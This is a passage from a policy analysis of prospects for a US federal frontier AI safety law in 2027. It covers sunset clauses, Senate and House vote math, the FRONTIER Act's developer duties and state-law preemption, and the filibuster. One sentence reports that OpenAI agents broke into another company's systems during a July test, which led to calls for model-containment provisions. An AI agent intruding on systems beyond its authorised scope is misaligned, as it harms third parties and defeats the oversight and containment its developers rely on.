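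Defenders of permanent laws reply that an agency can keep them up to date. Congress passed the 1998 children's privacy act, for example, in the same spending package as the internet tax ban, with no expiry date. The statute lists kinds of personal information and lets the FTC add others that would allow someone to contact a child. The FTC used this authority to add photos, voice recordings and location data in 2013, and biometric data such as fingerprints in 2025. After *Loper Bright*, an express grant of authority like this one matters more than it did in 1998.

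Permanent laws also give companies a reason to comply. Maltzman and Shipan note that people who expect a law to disappear will avoid spending money to follow it. A developer that has to build a secure facility to protect its model weights might well delay if the requirement could end in two years. Expiration dates can end a useful law by accident or turn its renewal into a bargaining chip. The legal protections for sharing information about cyberattacks, which lapse on December 11, face those risks now.

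Relying on agencies to update the rules has two weaknesses. Agencies can be slow. The FTC's 2025 changes came from a review it began in 2019, when the most advanced language models could barely write a coherent page. Agencies can also loosen rules, and a new administration can repeal a regulation without Congress, though this takes longer than revoking an executive order. If Congress wants to protect a rule from future administrations, it has to put the rule in the statute itself, which also prevents the agency from updating it.

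Drafters can decide separately how long each part of a law should last. A statute could make the agency, its powers and the basic duties of developers permanent, while requiring the agency to review its technical thresholds every year or two. Congress could put an expiry date on the preemption clause alone.

In 1996 Congress barred states from passing certain laws on credit reporting, but only until January 2004. Lenders wanted the bar to continue, and in December 2003 Congress made it permanent in a law that also gave consumers free annual credit reports. A federal AI law could work the same way if its override of state rules expired before the duties it placed on AI companies. The companies would then have to negotiate and offer something to renew the override. If the duties expired first, the companies would have no reason to negotiate, and people harmed by their products would have neither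 federal nor state rules to rely on. Companies would probably resist an override that expired first, both because it would force them to negotiate and because they would have to keep preparing for the return of 50 sets of state rules.

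## Whether Congress can pass a standalone AI law

Most of the features that make an AI law last, such as clear duties for companies and a precise override of state laws, are easiest to write in a standalone bill that committees have had time to work on. From January 2027, Democrats can pass such a bill in the House by themselves, but they will need Republican votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto it.

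### The votes available in January

By December 4, Democrats had won 260 House seats and Republicans 173 (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). The 260th seat came from a recount in Minnesota, which the state was due to certify on December 8. The other two seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoffs on December 12 (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). In the Senate, Alaska's certified result made Mary Peltola the 56th member of the Democratic caucus (Gooding, 2026, *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*). The caucus includes two senators who don't belong to the party.

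| Path to becoming law | House votes | Senate votes | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump signs; filibuster stays | 218 | 60 | None in the House, 4 in the Senate |
| Trump signs; filibuster abolished | 218 | 51 | None |
| Congress overrides a veto | 290 | 67 | 30 in the House, 11 in the Senate |

The table assumes that every member votes and that Democrats vote together. If Democrats win both Louisiana runoffs, they will need the votes of 28 House Republicans to override a veto.

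House Democrats could lose 42 of their members and still pass a bill. In Lee (2026), *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*, the political scientist Michele Swers explains that small groups "wield a lot of influence" when a majority is narrow. With this larger majority, a few rebels will find it harder to hold up bills the way Republican rebels held up the defense bill in 2025 and 2026. But Republicans held dozens of the Democrats' seats until November, and new members from those districts may not want to vote for a large new regulatory program.

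Cloture takes three-fifths of all sworn senators, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. An override takes only two-thirds of those voting, so each absence can lower the number of votes needed. If 16 Republican senators stayed away, the 56 Democrats would be exactly two-thirds of the 84 who voted. In the House, Democrats would reach two-thirds if 45 Republicans were absent. Republicans who want an AI law could therefore help override a veto without voting against Trump, although so many absences would almost certainly be noticed.

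Trump could also do nothing. The bill would then become law after his ten days to decide, if Congress was still in session.

Overriding a veto would be very difficult. When Congress overrode Trump's veto of the defense bill at the end of 2020, 109 House Republicans voted with the Democrats. But Trump was about to leave office, and Congress had passed a defense bill every year for decades. An AI bill would have neither advantage, so its supporters will probably have to write one that Trump won't veto.

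Finding four Republican senators is more realistic. Josh Hawley has a bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, that would set up a testing program for advanced AI at the Energy Department. Ted Cruz and John Thune are working on a different bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. But Cruz led the 2025 attempt to stop states from enforcing AI laws, and Hawley fought it, so a clause that wins one senator's vote could lose the other's.

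### The Take It Down Act

Congress passed one standalone AI-related bill in 2025, the Take It Down Act. The law makes it a crime to knowingly publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires websites and apps to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Senators Cruz and Klobuchar sponsored the bill, and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent on February 13. The House passed it under suspension of the rules on April 28, 409 to 2, and Trump signed it on May 19.

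The sponsors had first tried to pass the proposal as part of a larger bill. The Senate passed an earlier version in December 2024, and congressional leaders put it in that month's package to keep the government open. Trump and Elon Musk attacked the package for its length, and leaders replaced it with a much shorter bill that left the proposal out. The proposal had no serious opponents, so attaching it to a contested bill only made it more likely to fail.

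Several things made the bill easy to pass. Its supporters could point to real victims, including a Texas teenager whose classmate had made fake nude pictures of her. Melania Trump campaigned for it, which made a veto very unlikely. Cruz chaired the Senate committee that handled it. Large platforms such as Meta and Snap supported it, probably because the removal duty resembled their existing system for copyright complaints. The bill created no new agency and did not override state laws on deepfakes, so state officials had no reason to oppose it. Civil liberties groups warned that platforms would remove lawful images to be safe, but no senator objected on those grounds.

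A bill on frontier AI has few of these advantages. It aims to prevent disasters that have not happened, it puts costly duties on a few rich companies, and it needs someone to administer it. Klobuchar and Cruz may work together again, but their agreement on fake nude images is weak evidence that they would agree on inspecting AI laboratories.

Even a popular, narrow bill can stall. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or spread them. The Senate passed a version in 2024, but it died in the House. The Senate passed another version on January 13, 2026, but it was not yet law when Steptoe (2026) published its list of federal AI bills in June.

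### The main proposals of 2026

The broadest bill came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On June 4 they released a discussion draft, which sponsors publish for comment before introducing a bill. The 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, covered AI safety, workforce training, cybersecurity and many other topics. On July 23 they introduced a shorter standalone bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The table compares both with the White House position in Trump's executive orders of December 2025 and June 2026.

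| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July) | White House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers | Large developers publish safety frameworks and undergo audits | Frontier developers publish a report on each new model and report safety incidents; large ones add frameworks and yearly audits; the largest add continuing outside review | None that bind; developers may offer models for government testing before release |
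| Regulator | Commerce Department | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security | No new one; the National Security Agency decides which models the voluntary tests cover |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | None |
| Floor or ceiling | Ceiling for state laws on AI development | Ceiling for state rules on frontier safety reports, audits and incidents | Ceiling for conflicting state laws, with exceptions such as child safety |
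| Expiry | Preemption ends after three years | None in the sponsors' summary | No date in either order |

According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the June draft would have applied its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers would have had to explain in their frameworks how they would detect and limit a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model would kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

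Readers disagreed about how the June draft would affect the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would leave them alone, but the law firm DLA Piper (2026) concluded that it could preempt all three. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" them. Roll Call pointed out that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing state laws and preempting them.

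The FRONTIER Act is clearer about which laws it would displace. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the three laws as examples. States could still enforce general laws, laws protecting minors, and rules for the people and businesses that use AI.

The bill classifies developers by computing power, revenue and spending on AI development. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. It is "large" if, over three years, it has more than $50 million in revenue and spends at least $1 billion on AI development. "Very large" means more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. The revised test would cover a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells very little, which the June draft would not have covered.

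The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require each very large developer to hire an independent verification organization, a private reviewer licensed by the Commerce Department, and give it access to unredacted records. The reviewer would decide whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This definition sets no limit on the risk itself, so a company could argue that a model worth hundreds of billions of dollars to the economy justifies a good deal of danger. The developer would also pay its reviewer, although the bill requires the reviewer to be independent of the industry.

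The bill still has drafting problems. It lets the under secretary raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them, so if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. Some cross-references also cite lettered subsections in a section whose subsections are numbered. A committee could fix these problems quickly, which is one advantage of the committee process.

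By the fall, the sponsors had not got the bill that far. In August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing for a September markup, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. He also wanted the bill to cover containing models, after OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July. On September 16 Trahan and Don Beyer, another Virginia Democrat, were still urging House leaders to act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The bill will lapse on January 3 unless Congress passes it first.

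### The bargain: national safety duties in return for preemption

Trahan and Obernolte's bills rest on a trade. AI companies accept federal safety duties, and in return states give up some of their power to regulate them. The case for the trade depends on four claims:

1. Companies build one model for the whole country, so one set of rules should cover how they build it.
2. The federal rules would protect people at least as well as the state laws they replace.
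3. Neither party can get what it wants without giving the other something.
4. Both halves of the bargain would last.

The claim that one product should have one set of rules is much stronger for building a model than for using it. A developer can't easily train one version for California and another for Texas, but a hospital in Texas can follow Texas rules when it uses the model. The FRONTIER Act roughly follows this distinction.

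States can answer that frontier safety laws aren't much of a patchwork. Only three states have them, and the laws have much in common, so a company that meets the strictest is probably close to meeting all of them. A federal floor would also cover the states that have no such law. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that states have acted as a backstop on technology while Congress stalled, and called preemption a "generational mistake".

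The companies' best reply is that a fourth or tenth state to act might demand a different kind of audit or forbid something that another state requires. This fear is reasonable, but it justifies a ceiling only on subjects that the federal law actually covers.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the AI safety group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The June draft did badly by that measure. It would have displaced a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on labeling AI-generated content, because both regulate how companies develop models.

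Labor unions and consumer advocates opposed that draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that it would trade away child safety, civil rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return". That is overstated, because the draft exempted laws on the use of AI. But if a civil rights law required a company to change how it trains a model, a court could have treated that requirement as a rule on development rather than use.

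The FRONTIER Act does much better. Its continuing outside reviews go further than California's SB 53, and it would still let states regulate employers that use AI to choose whom to fire. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, called it the strongest AI safety proposal so far and praised its narrower preemption of state law. Unions give up less under this version than under the June draft, but they also get less because the draft's workforce provisions are gone.

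Two gaps remain. SB 53 and the June draft both protect employees who report dangers, but the summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no whistleblower protections. The bill would also give large developers a year after enactment to publish their first federal framework. If it overrode state law immediately, California's requirement could end up to a year before anything replaced it. According to Capitol Releases, some of the bill's supporters want state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements are ready, which Congress could add in one sentence.

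**Democrats and Trump need each other to pass an AI law.** Democrats need four Republican senators and Trump's signature. Trump wants preemption of state AI laws and has failed to get much of it through executive orders, so it is the most valuable thing Democrats can offer. AI companies also have a reason to make a deal, because states keep passing laws.

Many people on both sides doubt they need the trade. In September Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies "can self-regulate", Roll Call reported, and Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Trump has since wavered. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they do not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported, but two weeks later he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

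The FRONTIER Act would also take power away from the White House. Its emergency orders would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but with limits:

- An initial order would last at most 45 days. A final one would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding.
- The secretary would have to state the basis for the order and what the developer must do to end it.
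- The developer could get a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

No federal official could restrict a frontier model over such a risk in any other way. If this had been law in June 2026, Anthropic would have had a hearing and a deadline when the Commerce Department made it withdraw its models. The department might still have avoided both by arguing that its letter was about exports. An administration that likes making private requests to companies has little reason to give up that freedom unless it gets preemption in return.

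Democrats have less need to compromise than they did in June. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has praised Trahan's work. But Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, objects to a weak federal standard and wants independent testing. For each Democratic senator who opposes the bill over preemption, it needs another Republican vote. If ten opposed it, the bill would need 14 Republicans for cloture. A bill without preemption would keep those ten but probably lose Trump and most of the Republicans.

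Some Democrats may prefer waiting to either option, because state laws would remain in force and a Democratic president might sign a stronger bill in 2029. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith 2026) says the midterms "could bring a federal standard" but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Waiting is risky, though, because a disaster could happen in 2027, before the next presidential election, and few states could stop a dangerous model by themselves.

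**Both halves would last.** The June draft gave the companies a wide override that ended after three years. The FRONTIER Act gives them a narrower one with no listed end date. Safety groups have reason to prefer the June draft on this point alone, because an end date gives them leverage. But three years is a long time in AI, and a wide override can do a lot of damage in that time. A narrow override with an end date would be better than either.

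The duties, which are the public's half of the bargain, could also weaken while the override stayed in place. A future majority could cut the fines to zero in a budget bill, but the Byrd rule would stop it from repealing the override the same way.

The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by letting the US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in, seek court orders requiring companies to comply, as well as fines. Those orders would still be available if Congress removed the fines. But once the federal government sues a very large developer over its outside reviews, states cannot start their own cases over the same violations, and any they have already started must pause. A US attorney general friendly to the industry could file a weak case and keep the states out while it lasted.

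Companies also object that continuing outside review would expose their most valuable secrets to another organization, and that a 45-day suspension could cause a developer to lose its lead. They would have to trust reviewers in a market that barely exists, which is why the bill requires a yearly report on whether there are enough of them. The largest developers could comply more easily than a rival just crossing the spending threshold, so the rules might protect them from competition. The sponsors respond that the duties increase with a developer's size. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the duties would fall on only a "handful of companies".

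### Which committee would write the law

A committee also has to write the bargain, and the rival bills involve different committees because they put different departments in charge. The FRONTIER Act relies on the Commerce Department, while Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, according to Roll Call. Trahan prefers Commerce because the work there would be visible to the public "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus".

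A new Senate committee for AI could bring these subjects together. It could hire specialist staff, and a sponsor would have one chair to persuade instead of four or five. But existing chairs would have to give up jurisdiction, and Cantwell would lose the most, just as she gained the power to write the bill. The new committee would also spend its first months hiring and arguing over its jurisdiction, and companies would know which members to lobby.

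The Senate's rules favor the existing committees. The standing rules set out each permanent committee's jurisdiction, and ending debate on a change to those rules takes two-thirds of the senators voting. The Senate can create a temporary select committee with only an ordinary resolution, but unless that resolution lets the committee write bills, it can do little more than hold hearings and make recommendations.

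The Senate's reorganization after the September 11 attacks is a discouraging precedent for an AI committee. In 2004 it added homeland security to the Governmental Affairs Committee's name and responsibilities, but other committees kept jurisdiction over much of the Department of Homeland Security's work. Commerce kept airport security and the Coast Guard, and Judiciary kept the Secret Service and most of immigration. An AI committee would probably begin the same way, with Banking keeping chip exports and Armed Services keeping weapons. For the next two years, an agreement between Cantwell and Cruz, the senior members of the two parties on Commerce, would do more for an AI law than a new committee.

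### Ending or narrowing the filibuster

If Democrats cannot get four Republican votes, they could lower the number of votes they need. After a cloture vote on a bill failed with more than 50 votes in favor, the majority leader could use the nuclear option, as Harry Reid did for nominees in 2013. The Senate could then repeat the vote under the new precedent.

At least four members of the caucus publicly oppose the change, and two more defections would stop it. Democrats came close in January 2022, when they tried to let a voting rights bill pass by simple majority after an extended debate. They lost 48–52 because Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema voted with the Republicans. Both have since left the Senate.

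Supporters of ending the filibuster argue that a majority should be able to carry out the program it won on, and that a Senate that needs months to find 60 votes can't keep up with AI. Opponents in both parties want to keep it because they expect to be in the minority again. Trump repeatedly pressed Senate Republicans to abolish the filibuster while they held the majority, but they refused.

Ending the filibuster in 2027 would change AI policy very little while Trump is president. A bill he was willing to sign would almost certainly attract four Republican senators anyway, and he could veto any other bill. The change would mainly let Democrats send him bills to veto, which could help them in the 2028 campaign. It would matter from January 2029 if one party controlled the White House and both chambers.

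A narrower change, such as the Merkley–Daines plan for bipartisan bills, could do more in the meantime. Its effect would depend largely on how it defined "bipartisan". If one or two Republican supporters were enough, Hawley could nearly meet that requirement for a testing law by himself. But adopting the plan would take 67 votes, more than the 60-vote threshold it would replace. Democrats could create a similar exception with 51 votes by setting a precedent, though the next majority could widen it the same way.

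Laws passed by simple majority would also be easier to undo. Congress already has a simple-majority procedure for canceling recent federal regulations, and has used it to cancel technology rules. In October 2016, the Federal Communications Commission required internet providers to get customers' permission before sharing their browsing histories. Five months later, after Republicans had won the White House and kept both chambers, Congress canceled the rule by 50–48 in the Senate and 215–205 in the House. The cancellation also barred the commission from issuing a similar rule unless Congress authorized it.

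A law that is easier to repeal can still survive. In 2017 Senate Republicans needed only a simple majority to undo much of the 2010 health care law through a budget bill, but their last attempt failed 49–51. Millions of people had insurance under the law and would have noticed losing it. A frontier safety law would have no such constituency, because the people it protects would not know which disasters it had prevented, while developers would see their compliance costs.

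The filibuster therefore protects an AI law after it passes more than it protects many other laws. It also makes the preemption bargain easier to trust, because neither party can easily keep its own half and repeal the other's if changes take 60 votes. If changes took only 51, Democrats would risk a Republican majority in 2029 keeping the ceiling on state laws and removing the federal duties, and Republicans would risk the reverse.
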